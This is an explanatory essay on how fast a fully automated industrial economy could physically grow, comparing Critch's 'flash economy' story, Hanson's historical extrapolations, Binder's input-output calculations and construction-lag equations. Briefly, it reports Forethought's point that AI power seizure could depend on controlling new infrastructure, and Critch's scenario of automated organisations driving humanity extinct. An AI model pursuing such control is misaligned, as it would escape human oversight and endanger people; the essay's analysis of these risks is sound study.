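# Physical limits on how fast an automated industrial economy could grow

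## What is a flash economy, and what would doubling in weeks mean?

A flash economy is a hypothetical economy in which firms run by artificial intelligence transform production and trade too fast for people to respond. The idea is part of a wider debate about how economies would grow once machines can do every job needed to make more machines. At present a factory needs workers, and people take about two decades to raise and train, so the workforce limits how fast industry can expand. If robots and computers did all the work, they could build more factories, mines and power plants, along with the robots to run them. The rapid compounding growth that might follow is usually called an industrial explosion, the term used in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

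The speed matters for safety as well as economics. Forethought points out that many of the ways an AI system might seize power depend on controlling new physical infrastructure. A country that industrialised this way a year before its rivals could also gain a decisive military lead. Published guesses at the eventual doubling time range from a few days to a few years.

### Critch's stories

The phrase "flash economy" comes from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Critch tells several short stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it. "Multipolar" means that many AI systems, rather than one, hold power.

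The slower stories concern what Critch calls the production web. Companies adopt software that automates management, and competitors have to follow. Largely automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Robots and software replace the human workers at most of these firms "within a few years". Critch gives no growth rate for this version.

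The flash economy scenario tells the same story, but it happens faster. On day 1 a fictional company releases free software for automated bargaining. Developers use it to set up decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are programs that make deals and hold digital money without human managers. There are five DAOs by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 90 many of them can predict human institutions very reliably, and by day 150 they have business arrangements with almost every major company. Nearly all the activity up to this point is negotiation, research and publicity.

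Within the first six months, DAOs hire mining and construction companies and begin building large, well-defended facilities and the machines to run them. In months 6 to 12, one rich DAO builds free houses. Teams of ten carpenters, helped by robots, finish a house in six hours, and the project delivers 10,000 houses a day at first and 100,000 a day by the end of month 12. A tenfold rise in six months or less means the rate of building doubles at least every eight weeks. This pace depends on the robots, but Critch does not describe how they are made.

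The "factory-factories" appear in year two. These plants mine materials and build more plants like themselves. Each takes around six hours to assemble and builds five more a day until its resources run out. Critch doesn't state a doubling time, but if every plant adds five others each day, the number of plants grows sixfold daily and doubles in a little over nine hours. At that rate, one factory-factory would have about ten million descendants after nine days. Growth would be faster if new plants began reproducing on the day they were assembled.

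Critch tells the story "without taking a position" on how fast such events could really unfold, and asks readers to focus more on the competitive pressure driving them than on their pace. One reason for telling fast stories was that they contain the highest proportion of automated decisions, which makes them easier for a computer scientist to specify. The six-hour factory is therefore an illustration rather than a forecast, and judging whether anything like it is possible requires other evidence.

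### The arithmetic of doubling

A quantity that grows at a steady rate *g* follows the formula

Q(t) = Q(0) × exp(*g*t),

where t is time in years. Its doubling time, the time it takes to become twice as large, is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by *g*, or 0.693/*g*. Rates here are continuous, which makes little difference when growth is slow and a great deal when it is fast. A rate of 0.69 per year is what a newspaper would call growth of 100 per cent.

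| Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time | Size after one year, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 23 years | 1.03 |
| 0.69 | 1 year | 2 |
| 8.3 | 1 month | about 4,000 |
| 18 | 2 weeks | about 70 million |

As the last column shows, a doubling time measured in weeks could multiply industry 70-million-fold if it lasted a full year, which nobody expects. The serious claim is that growth might reach such a rate for a while before it runs into some limit.

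Physical capital means the factories, machines, vehicles, power plants and other durable equipment used in production. If all of it together made only more of itself, and we ignore wear and construction delays, the growth rate would be the amount of new equipment made in a year divided by the amount already there. To double every year, existing equipment would have to work fast enough to produce its own equivalent in about 17 months. Doubling takes less time than that because the new equipment also produces equipment. To double every two weeks, existing equipment would have to work fast enough to produce its own equivalent in about 20 days, including a new steelworks, chip plant, mine, port or power station for each one that already exists.

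This calculation depends on full automation, the assumption that robots and computers can do every task production needs. Robots are part of physical capital, so labour grows along with everything else. If production still needed human workers, doubling the machines but not the workers would leave many machines idle, and output would less than double.

### How fast things grow today

The world economy grew 3.5 per cent in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts 3.1 per cent for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At those rates, world output doubles every 20 to 23 years. The last doubling took about as long. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, puts output in 2019 at $74 trillion, twice that of 2000. India, the fastest-growing major economy, is on course to grow 7 per cent in 2026, a rate that would double its output in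 ten years.

Small countries that strike oil have grown much faster. Guyana's economy grew 62.3 per cent in 2022 (IMF, 2023) and averaged 47 per cent a year over 2022–24, the highest rate in the world (IMF, *Guyana*, 2025). At that average rate, an economy doubles in 1.8 years. The record for a single year may belong to Equatorial Guinea in 1997, although sources disagree about how much it grew. Macrotrends' *Equatorial Guinea GDP Growth Rate 1981-2025* gives 150 per cent, while Trading Economics, using figures from the regional central bank, gives 95 per cent. These rates imply doubling times of nine months and slightly more than a year, respectively.

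Neither country shows that an economy can keep growing this fast. Each was a small economy that made a one-off jump from having little oil to having a lot, using rigs and ships built in other countries. The IMF (2025) expects Guyana's growth to fall to an average of 14 per cent over the following five years. Equatorial Guinea's output per person grew by an average of 40 per cent a year from 1996 to 2004, according to the World Bank's *Equatorial Guinea Country Economic Memorandum* (2025). But its economy shrank by 6 per cent in 2025, and the World Bank's *Equatorial Guinea* overview projects a further contraction as its oil and gas decline.

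Automation could produce jumps of the same kind. Forethought estimates that AI systems directing human workers might raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from more productive individuals, threefold from better-run firms, and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs. A tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings, so over five years it would look like an economy doubling every 18 months. The growth would then stop, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. Output can keep doubling only if each round of production builds the equipment for the next.

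Gross domestic product (GDP), which adds up goods and services at market prices, can also mislead as a measure of this growth. Suppose an economy produces 50 machines and 50 haircuts a year, each selling for a dollar. If automation multiplies the number of machines by a thousand and cuts their price to a tenth of a cent, while haircuts stay the same, output rises 500-fold at the old prices but only doubles at the new ones. Both calculations are correct, and statisticians have to choose a compromise between them. Something similar already happens with digital goods. A Financial Times column on the economist William Nordhaus's work, reprinted in Gulf News as *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy*, notes that the share of spending going to products such as computers, films and games has been falling because their prices are collapsing. It is therefore safer to measure an industrial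 explosion in physical quantities, such as tonnes of steel, gigawatts of generating capacity and numbers of robots.

The world's stock of robots takes years to double. In May 2025 Forethought put the most recent doubling at six years. Newer figures put it at between six and seven, with 5 million industrial robots in factories in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), compared with just over 2.4 million in 2018 (IFR, *President's Report*, 2019) and 2.7 million in 2019 (IFR, *Record 2.7 Million Robots Work in Factories Around the Globe*, 2020). Growth has also slowed. At the 2014–2019 rate the stock would double in under six years, but at the 2025 rate of 9 per cent it would take eight. These robots depend on human labour at every stage of their manufacture, but Forethought tentatively estimates that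 robots able to build one another with today's technology would have a doubling time of roughly one year at first, falling eventually to days or weeks.

### Where "weeks" came from

The economist Robin Hanson arrived at a doubling time of weeks by extrapolating from economic history, without estimating how fast robots could build one another. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), he wrote that the world might within about 50 years enter a new era of growth with a doubling time "between one month and four years". He gave the fuller argument in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000).

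Hanson took estimates of total world output at 54 dates over two million years. Nobody measured output for most of that span, so the economic historian Brad De Long had inferred it from population estimates. Hanson then fitted a curve that joins three periods of steady exponential growth. The economy doubled every 224,000 years in the foraging era, every 909 years in the farming era, and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Output over the past century actually doubled more slowly, about every 15 years. Hanson explains in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that the model treats the transition from farming to industry as unfinished, with growth still rising towards its final pace.

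Hanson forecasts the next era's doubling time by dividing the industrial economy's doubling time, 6.3 years, by the speedups between earlier eras. Farming growth was about 246 times faster than foraging growth, and industrial growth was about 144 times faster than farming growth. A third ratio, roughly 150, compares the growth of foraging populations with that of the largest animal brains, which doubled every 34 million years. If the next era speeds up by one of these factors, the economy would double every 1.3, 2.3 or 2.1 weeks, respectively.

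This result is fragile even if one accepts the method behind it. Hanson also fitted a simple sum of four exponentials, which matched the data almost as well (an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7) but gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. When Hanson fitted both models to data from before 1900 and used them to predict twentieth-century growth, the four-part sum gave 35-fold and the favoured three-era model 22-fold, while actual growth was 37-fold. The favoured model has not done well since, either. In it, industry overtakes farming in 2020, when its equations imply world growth of about 5.5 per cent a year and rising, well above the 3.5 per cent of 2025. Hanson has been fairly open about the weaknesses. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days, and the later blog post *Testing My Growth Model*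 describes the data on the earliest eras as "pretty poor".

The main problem with the series, which better data would not fix, is that it contains no information about how quickly machines can make machines. For most of history, output grew because population grew. Larger populations had more ideas, which raised output and fed more people. That loop broke around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children, and growth has been roughly constant since about 1900, as Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* recounts. People in those earlier eras also multiplied more slowly than they could have. Human populations with plenty of land have doubled in about 25 years, but foragers took 224,000 years. The long doubling times reflect famine, disease and the slow spread of techniques, so the ratios between them cannot show how long it takes to build a steelworks.

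The history does give a reason not to treat today's growth rate as a law of nature, since a farmer in 1600 would have found a 15-year doubling absurd. Hanson goes further, arguing that if the pattern holds, it is "hard to escape the conclusion" that a very dramatic change will probably come within a century. He grants that it is "hard to see in much detail" how an economy could grow that fast, but finds some support outside the historical series. Computer hardware had been doubling every year or two, several observers expected computers to take over most human labour, and formal models suggested that the economy might then double in a year or much less. Others speculated that mature nanotechnology would allow still faster growth.

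### What can speed up without new plant

Some parts of a flash economy need hardly any new equipment. Contracts, designs, software and plans are information, and once one AI system can produce them, so can every copy of it. According to Forethought, a developer that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies straight away, whereas the inventor of a perfect humanoid robot would wait years for the millionth one. Existing factories could also run longer hours with fewer stoppages, but this would be a one-off gain because a week has only 168 hours.

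New plant is different because building it uses up the output of old plant. A better furnace design yields no steel until somebody builds the furnace, which takes steel, electricity and machine time from existing industry. Better designs still help, perhaps a lot. If they halved the equipment and materials needed to make a robot, the robot population could grow twice as fast. But this means changing what machines can physically make in a week, which is much harder to speed up than a negotiation. The DAOs in Critch's story could plausibly get through their first 150 days on computers that already exist. But to assemble a factory in six hours, they would need mines, smelters and machine tools able to deliver a factory's worth of parts every six hours for each factory under construction.

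## How fast could today's machines reproduce themselves?

Industry already builds steelworks, power stations and machine tools, and official statistics record roughly how much of each goes into making the others. Economists can use those records to estimate how fast the whole collection could reproduce itself if the supply of human workers never limited it. The most detailed estimate, from 2026, is that a fully automated economy that still made everything the way American firms did in 2017 would double in 9 to 14 months. That is roughly twenty times faster than the world economy grows now, but more than ten times slower than a doubling every three weeks.

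### Calculating the maximum growth rate

The calculation starts from input-output tables, which show what every industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, gives the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the tables from a survey of businesses that the Census Bureau runs every five years. This takes so long that the newest full set describes 2017, as Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), explains in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.

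These tables list what a factory uses up, such as the sheet steel in a car plant. Growth also depends on equipment such as the plant's presses, which nobody else can use while the plant is running. Companion tables record the value of the equipment and buildings in each industry. Dividing that value by the industry's yearly output gives the capital tied up per dollar of yearly output.

A model economy makes only machines and power plants. Each $1 of yearly machine output requires a stock of $0.60 of machines and $0.40 of power plants. Each $1 of yearly power-plant output requires a stock of $1.00 of machines and $0.50 of power plants. Nothing wears out, and all output goes into expansion.

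Suppose this economy makes $50 of machines and $50 of power plants a year. To do so, it needs $80 of machines (0.60 × 50 + 1.00 × 50) and $45 of power plants (0.40 × 50 + 0.50 × 50). Its stock of machines therefore grows at 50/80, or 0.63 per year, and its stock of power plants at 50/45, or 1.11 per year. It will soon have power plants with no machines to run. If it makes $75 of machines and $25 of power plants instead, it will run short of power plants, because their stock grows at only 0.59 per year.

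The best mix lies in between, where both stocks grow at the same rate *g*. Writing *m* and *p* for the yearly output of machines and power plants, that means

*m* = *g* × (0.60*m* + 1.00*p*)

*p* = *g* × (0.40*m* + 0.50*p*)

Each line sets output equal to the growth rate times the stock that has to grow. Eliminating *m* and *p* leaves a quadratic equation for 1/*g*,

(1/*g* − 0.60) × (1/*g* − 0.50) = 1.00 × 0.40,

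whose positive solution is 1/*g* = 1.184. So *g* is about 0.84 per year, the economy doubles in about ten months, and machines make up 63 per cent of its output. No other mix can keep up a faster pace, because one of the two stocks would lag and hold back the other.

The four numbers in the example form a matrix that converts a list of outputs into a list of the capital needed to produce them. The two lists have the same proportions for only one mix of outputs, called an eigenvector. For that mix, the matrix multiplies every output by the same number, called the eigenvalue. Here the eigenvalue is 1.184, which means the economy's capital is worth 1.184 years of its output. The growth rate is 1 divided by the eigenvalue.

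A real economy also uses up materials and has to replace worn-out equipment. If *x* is the list of outputs, the full equation is

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*.

Three matrices list what each industry needs per dollar of output: *A* holds the materials and services it uses up, *D* the replacements for worn-out capital, and *K* the capital it ties up. If consumers take none of the output, the growth rate *g* is now 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of (*I* − *A* − *D*)⁻¹*K*, where *I* is the identity matrix. In the two-good example, if a tenth of all capital wore out each year, *g* would fall from 0.84 to 0.74. If each industry also used up a fifth of its own product, *g* would fall further, to 0.58.

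With hundreds of industries, the calculation requires a computer, but the idea is the same. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, which concerns matrices without negative entries, guarantees that one balanced mix exists with some output from every industry. The maximum growth rate is also called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the theory of such economies.

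### Binder's calculation

Binder applied this method to the US economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the first part of a series. A revision on 9 May 2026 made the assumptions about robots and computing more realistic, which lowered the growth rates somewhat. The published tables cover 402 industries, and Binder uses the 398 products that match an industry. The model includes about $34 trillion of capital. Private equipment and buildings account for $27 trillion, and the rest is the roads, water systems and public power utilities that private firms depend on.

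Today's economy puts little of its output into expansion because industry still needs human workers. According to Binder, Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. The maximum growth rate is the rate the economy would reach if it reinvested all its output.

The growth rate depends heavily on how many hours the equipment runs. Binder considers four cases: plants run as they do now, at full capacity within their existing shifts, day and night as in a wartime emergency with normal pauses for maintenance and tool changes, or all 168 hours of the week without pauses, which is the theoretical maximum. Running a machine twice as long halves the capital needed per dollar of output, though each tonne of steel still takes the same ore and coal. With free labour, growth ranges from 0.61 per year at current hours to 1.38 at 168 hours.

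Labour would still cost money, since someone has to build the robots and computers that replace workers. Binder assumes a humanoid robot body costing $30,000, made in plants much like today's car factories. Binder estimates that robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but firms make them in small numbers with a lot of custom engineering. The Chinese firm Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for a price of $20,000 for a full-sized one. A robot working around the clock would do the work of about four people. If that work is worth $30 an hour, it would cover the robot's $30,000 cost in six weeks.

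Every automated worker, manual or not, also needs computing power. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and performs about 30 petaflops (30 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second). Binder takes one petaflop as enough to match a human brain, following a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. Since people work only about 2,000 hours a year, one server could replace about 130 of them, at a cost of some $3,300 each. At the model's average pay of $70,000, the server would repay its cost in about 17 days. (Binder's text says about a week, but the growth calculation uses the slower figure.)

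Replacing a dollar of a manual worker's yearly pay therefore takes about 10 cents' worth of robot and 5 cents' worth of data centre. That is little compared with the value of the machines and buildings the worker was using, so growth falls only slightly. Binder then allows for costlier mining and fuel, and for the time it takes to install equipment and put up buildings.

| How intensively plant runs | Growth rate (per year) with free labour | With robots and computing | With both at ten times the cost | At the original cost, after mining and delays | Doubling time in that last case |
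|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current hours | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 18 months |
| Full capacity, existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 15 months |
| Emergency | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 14 months |
| 168 hours a week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 9 months |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall somewhere between the emergency and 168-hour cases, which gives the range of 9 to 14 months. The 14-month figure looks more reliable than the 9-month one. Machines have to cool down and cutting tools wear out, whether people or robots run them. The model also draws on employees' average working week, 46 hours for mines and 40 for building sites, but machines can run for longer than one worker's week. Many large mines already run day and night in shifts, so the 168-hour case probably overstates their idle time. Binder also assumes that a machine ages at the same rate however hard it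 works. If wear rose in line with output, the free-labour growth rate would be about 0.025 lower in the emergency case and 0.09 lower at 168 hours.

According to the May table, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would cut growth in the emergency case from 0.79 to 0.46 per year. That lengthens the doubling time from about 10 months to 18, before any allowance for mining or delays, though Binder's August essay plays down the effect. A factor of ten is not an extreme case for computing, because Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing needed to match the brain spans four orders of magnitude, and the top of that range is about a hundred times the figure Binder uses. Judging by how growth falls across the table, a hundredfold rise in the cost of both robots and computing would reduce growth to 0.1 per year or less.

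Binder reasonably replies that the cost of any given AI ability has been falling fast. Even if the first AI workers cost as much as people, Binder expects them to cost a fraction as much within a year. So if the price keeps falling, expensive computing might delay rapid growth only briefly.

To grow at the maximum rate, the economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion* has to raise construction from today's 4.7 per cent of output to 19.5 per cent, machinery from 1.1 to 17.1, and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7. Robot manufacturing and data centres together account for only about 2 per cent. The 9-to-14-month figure therefore applies only after the economy has shifted towards heavy industry, which Binder expects to take several years.

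As a check, Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using coarser tables with 45 sectors. Growth averages 0.54 per year, a doubling time of 1.3 years, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data are unreliable. The US growth rate is also 0.54 with these tables, compared with 0.61 with the detailed ones, so the coarser data seem to lower the result a little.

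The results vary widely among countries. Germany, famous for its machine tools, has the lowest figure at 0.39, compared with 0.51 for Greece and 0.68 for France. German and French factories surely don't differ that much in how fast they could copy themselves. The spread more likely reflects differences in how statisticians value capital or how heavily firms used it in 2018. The check supports an answer of one to two years at current hours, but it isn't precise enough to support the second decimal place. It also leaves out China, the world's largest manufacturer.

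### Two shortcuts from Forethought

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote Forethought's research note, reached their initial doubling time of about a year by two simpler methods. One compares the value that factories add in a year with the value of the factories. In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would take about two years to produce its own equivalent. The note prints both totals in billions, but they must be trillions. Binder puts all private equipment and buildings in the country at $27 trillion, and manufacturing can hardly be a five-thousandth of that. The slip doesn't affect the ratio. (The note also prints the formula upside down, then does the sum the right way round.)

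Davidson and Hadshar treat those two years as the doubling time. With compounding, however, capital growing at a rate of 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 per year, doubles in about 17 months. If a tenth of the capital wore out each year, the doubling time would rise to 22 months, close to their estimate.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year estimate. Two factors lengthen it: large factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out labour, which makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital. But automated factories could run at night, and Davidson and Hadshar think that highly capable AI managers might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They settle on roughly a year or less. That figure depends heavily on the gain from better management, which is a guess and is absent from Binder's model.

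This comparison also assumes that manufacturing could expand alone. New factories need mines, railways and power stations, some of which require far more capital per dollar of output than a factory does. Input-output tables account for these needs. The simpler comparison gives a similar answer partly because its omissions have opposite effects on the result.

Forethought's other method estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night, under expert direction, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

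Davidson and Hadshar reject five months as a doubling time because the price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. If a firm spreads the cost of a plant over ten years of production, each year's robots cover about a tenth of it. An industry that doubles every year has to build a whole new plant in that time, so the plant cost that each year's robots must cover rises about tenfold. Faster construction also costs more. New factories now take one to two years to build, and doubling in five months would mean building them in weeks.

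These penalties stop mattering much at a doubling time of about two years, so Davidson and Hadshar raise their estimate to one to two years. They then halve it because they assume that human brainwork accounts for half the cost of a robot and that AI would do this work for almost nothing. That again gives about a year or less, though they put less weight on this method. They call the work a rough research note, and after considering how the robots might arrive in practice, they describe the initial doubling time as "on the order of a few years".

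A robot's payback time is a poor guide to how fast an economy can grow. In Binder's figures, a robot repays its cost in six weeks, yet the economy it works in takes around a year to double. The robot earns so much because it works in a factory full of other equipment. Doubling industry requires copying that equipment too, and robots are among the smallest and cheapest parts of what has to be copied.

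### Shulman's estimate

The independent researcher Carl Shulman made a similar argument two years before Forethought. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023), he imagines a $50,000 robot that does factory work worth a few hundred thousand dollars a year, so it repays its cost in months. An AI chip could repay its cost even faster. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (2024), he prices a leading chip at about $30,000. If it could do the work of a professional paid $100 an hour, it would repay that in 300 hours, which is less than two weeks of continuous operation.

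Shulman separates this financial return from physical reproduction. The chipmaker TSMC took in about $70 billion in 2022, using plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. If a buyer wanted to double chip production within a year, the price of that year's chips would have to cover the new plant, making them much more expensive. Shulman thinks buyers could pay that price, given how much each chip would earn.

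Shulman estimates that doubling the number of robots within a year could raise capital costs tenfold, for the same reason that Davidson and Hadshar give. But Shulman also expects costs to fall tenfold or more as production expands, machines replace human labour and AI improves the designs. The two effects cancel, so the doubling time starts at less than a year and later falls to months.

Shulman's result depends on that tenfold saving, which he offers as a judgement, without a calculation. Without the saving, a robot might cost as much as $500,000 and take a year or two to repay its cost, which is close to the other estimates. Shulman's estimate of months and Binder's of a year differ mostly because Shulman assumes production methods improve, while Binder deliberately holds them fixed.

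### Hanson's model

An older estimate also lands near a year and a half, for quite different reasons. Before anyone applied input-output tables to the question, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), modified a standard model of economic growth so that computers could replace people. Output depends on labour, computers, other capital and the general level of technology. Once machines can do human jobs, Hanson's formula for growth becomes

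*g* = (*a* + *s* × *c*) / (1 − *b* − *s*).

Here *a* is the growth of general technology, 1 per cent a year, and *c* is the rate at which computer prices fall, about 0.35 a year because Hanson assumes they halve every two years. The share of output that goes to ordinary capital, *b*, is 0.5, and the combined share of labour and computers, *s*, is 0.27. With these values the economy grows at a rate of 0.45 per year, doubling every 18 months, compared with 4.3 per cent a year before machines took over the work.

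Nearly all of that growth comes from cheaper computers. If computer prices stopped falling, *c* would be zero and the same formula would give about 4 per cent a year, close to the growth rate before automation. The rate is that low because Hanson, to be conservative, assumes that doubling every input less than doubles output. Binder assumes that doubling the number of factories, mines and robots doubles output, and so gets rapid growth without technical progress.

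Hanson's model also assumes that new capital appears instantly and never wears out. Its result is sensitive to its assumptions. When Hanson raises the shares by a fifth, and lowers technical progress to keep growth before automation about the same, the doubling time drops from 18 months to under 6. Binder lists Hanson among the estimates that agree with a doubling time of about a year, but Hanson's 18 months comes from the price of chips and doesn't measure how long a steelworks takes to make another steelworks.

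### What the tables leave out

Binder cites one good precedent for trusting input-output tables. In 1945, Leontief used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. But this was a fairly easy test. American industry changed a good deal in those five years, though far less than it would in Binder's fastest-growing economy, where machinery's share of output rises to sixteen times its former level.

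The entries in the tables are averages over all existing plants, while growth depends on the next plant. A new steel mill should need less energy and capital than the average existing one, and Binder points out that firms designed their current methods around human workers and human wages. But a new plant may also do worse than average, because the best ore deposits, harbours and dam sites are already in use. The method also fixes the inputs for each product, so it doesn't allow a firm to switch to aluminium when copper runs short. On balance, holding inputs fixed probably makes the growth estimate too low over several doublings, since an economy with abundant AI engineers would surely find cheaper ways to build things. It could easily make the estimate too high for a year or two, while some part of the supply chain catches up.

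Averages can also hide a bottleneck. The model has 398 products, but the BEA reports capital for only about 70 broader industries, so each detailed industry in the model uses its group's figure. A plant that makes the most advanced chips, or the lithography machines that print them, may need far more capital per dollar of output than the rest of its group. A shortage of one type of machine would barely show in the totals, but it could delay all the production that depends on that machine.

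Automation would change prices drastically, but that alone doesn't invalidate a calculation made in dollars. Suppose the price of power plants in the two-good example halves. A dollar's worth of machine output now ties up $0.20 of power plants instead of $0.40, because the same plants cost less. A dollar's worth of power-plant output ties up $2.00 of machines instead of $1.00, because a dollar now buys twice as much power plant. The growth rate is still 0.84, because a price change only changes the units, like switching from tonnes to pounds.

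Measuring in dollars does cause errors when one row of the table mixes different goods, or when customers pay different prices for the same thing. The category "machinery" covers both cheap pumps and very precise machine tools, and an economy focused on reproducing itself might need much more of the expensive kind. Profits cause errors in the other direction. Part of the price of an AI chip is the designer's markup, which requires no steel or electricity, so the model may overstate how much industry it takes to make one.

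Binder's *K* is also too small, and the growth rate too high, to the extent that old machines still work well. The BEA subtracts depreciation from its capital figures, so it may count a ten-year-old press at half its original price even if the press stamps as many parts as ever. A growing economy has to buy new presses at full price. The error could be substantial for buildings, which depreciate in the accounts for decades while remaining usable.

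Full automation is the largest assumption, and the tables can't be used to test it. Binder assumes a robot that costs as much as a car and can do any manual job in a mine, a foundry or a chip plant, while today's robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. However, the assumption only has to hold for construction, machining, assembly, mining and the services those industries buy. As Binder argues, whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters doesn't affect how fast factories can build factories.

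### How independent are the estimates?

Binder, Forethought, Shulman and Hanson all put the first doubling time between several months and two years. Their estimates are not fully independent, so they amount to closer to one and a half lines of evidence than four.

Several of these estimates come from people who share data, methods and advice, so they may share mistakes too. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt for suggesting the comparison of factory output with factory capital. Binder's project built on earlier work by Arnscheidt and Adin Richards, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments. Both studies use BEA figures. Shulman told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Davidson's earlier report on the speed of AI progress grew out of Shulman's own work, and that Shulman advised on it. At the time, Shulman was also an adviser to Open Philanthropy, which has since been renamed and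 where Binder now works. Hanson worked separately and much earlier, and got a similar number from a different mechanism, so that match is largely a coincidence.

The OECD figures are the best independent evidence because other governments collected them, although Binder analysed them with the same method. Anyone can also check the central fact that American manufacturers own capital worth about two years of the value they add and don't run most of it at night. Given that fact, it is hard to justify an estimated doubling time of a few weeks without assuming much better machines, and just as hard to justify one of several decades if robots can do all the work.

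A stronger test than any of these four estimates would use physical quantities instead of money. Engineers could take a real group of factories, mines and power plants, count the machine-hours and tonnes of material needed to build a second set, and calculate how long the first set would take to supply them.

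## How much do building times slow growth?

A construction lag is the delay between committing materials to a new plant and getting output from it. Steel in a half-built factory produces nothing, and a fast-growing economy always has a large share of its new equipment unfinished. If industry doubles about once a year, the delay adds a few months to each doubling. For industry to double every two weeks, construction would also have to take only weeks, because no plausible gain in productivity could make up for a longer delay.

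### The lag equation

Suppose that existing capital, K, turns out new capital at a rate of *a* per year, and that each new piece enters service T years after industry made it. The capital entering service today is then the output of the smaller stock that existed T years ago:

dK/dt = *a* × K(t − T).

If capital grows steadily at a rate *g*, the stock T years ago was smaller than today's by a factor of exp(−*g*T). So

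*g* = *a* × exp(−*g*T).

Because *g* appears on both sides of the equation, the easiest way to find it is to guess and correct. If *a* is 0.8 per year, about what Binder found for an economy running its plants on an emergency footing, before any allowance for delays, the economy would double in ten months without a lag. With a six-month lag, a first guess of 0.6 for *g* gives 0.8 × exp(−0.3), or 0.593. Putting 0.593 back in gives 0.595, and the answer settles at 0.59, a doubling time of 14 months. A one-year lag gives 0.49 per year (17 months), and a three-year lag gives 0.31 (27 months). Even with the three-year lag, the economy doubles in less time than a plant takes to build, because industry starts new plants long before it finishes the earlier ones.

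The same equation gives the productivity that a chosen doubling time requires. If the doubling time is D, the economy doubles T/D times during the lag, so exp(*g*T) equals 2^(T/D) and

*a* = *g* × 2^(T/D).

Each doubling of the economy while a plant is under construction therefore doubles the productivity the economy needs. Doubling every two weeks means a growth rate of 18 per year. A six-month lag spans 13 doublings, so the required productivity, *a*, is 18 × 2^13, or roughly 150,000 per year. Industry would have to produce the equivalent of itself every three and a half minutes. If the lag were only two weeks, *a* would have to be 36 per year, or one equivalent every ten days. That is still 45 times Binder's figure, but its feasibility is at least debatable.

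Better machines help less and less if the lag stays at six months:

| Productivity *a* (per year) | Doubling time with no lag | Doubling time with a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 months | 14 months |
| 8 | 1 month | 3.5 months |
| 80 | 3 days | 7 weeks |
| 800 | 8 hours | 4 weeks |
| 150,000 | 2 minutes | 2 weeks |

Treating all of a plant's materials as committed on the first day overstates the lag, because builders pour the foundations early and install the last machines just before opening. Binder therefore counts the effective lag as about half the construction time, which works well when growth is slow. If spending is even throughout a build lasting T years, the exact growth rate is ln(1 + *a*T)/T. For *a* = 0.8 and a six-month build, this gives 0.67 per year, compared with 0.68 for a simple three-month lag. The halving rule fails when growth is fast, because materials committed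 to the foundations 13 doublings before opening day forgo far more growth than everything added later. For a two-week doubling, spreading spending evenly over six months lowers the required *a* from 150,000 to about 16,000, or one copy of all industry every half hour.

Firms today hardly notice the cost of waiting for a plant to be built. Binder points out that if capital costs 5 per cent a year, a two-year wait adds about 10 per cent to the plant's price. In an economy growing at 0.8 per year, the same wait would multiply the price by five.

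Forethought argues that a five-month doubling requires a roughly fifty-fold speedup in construction, but the equation doesn't require such a large speedup. An economy with a six-month lag could also double in five months if its plant were 2.3 times as productive as it would need to be with no lag. That would be hard to achieve, but much easier than building factories fifty times faster.

### Factories, chip plants and power stations

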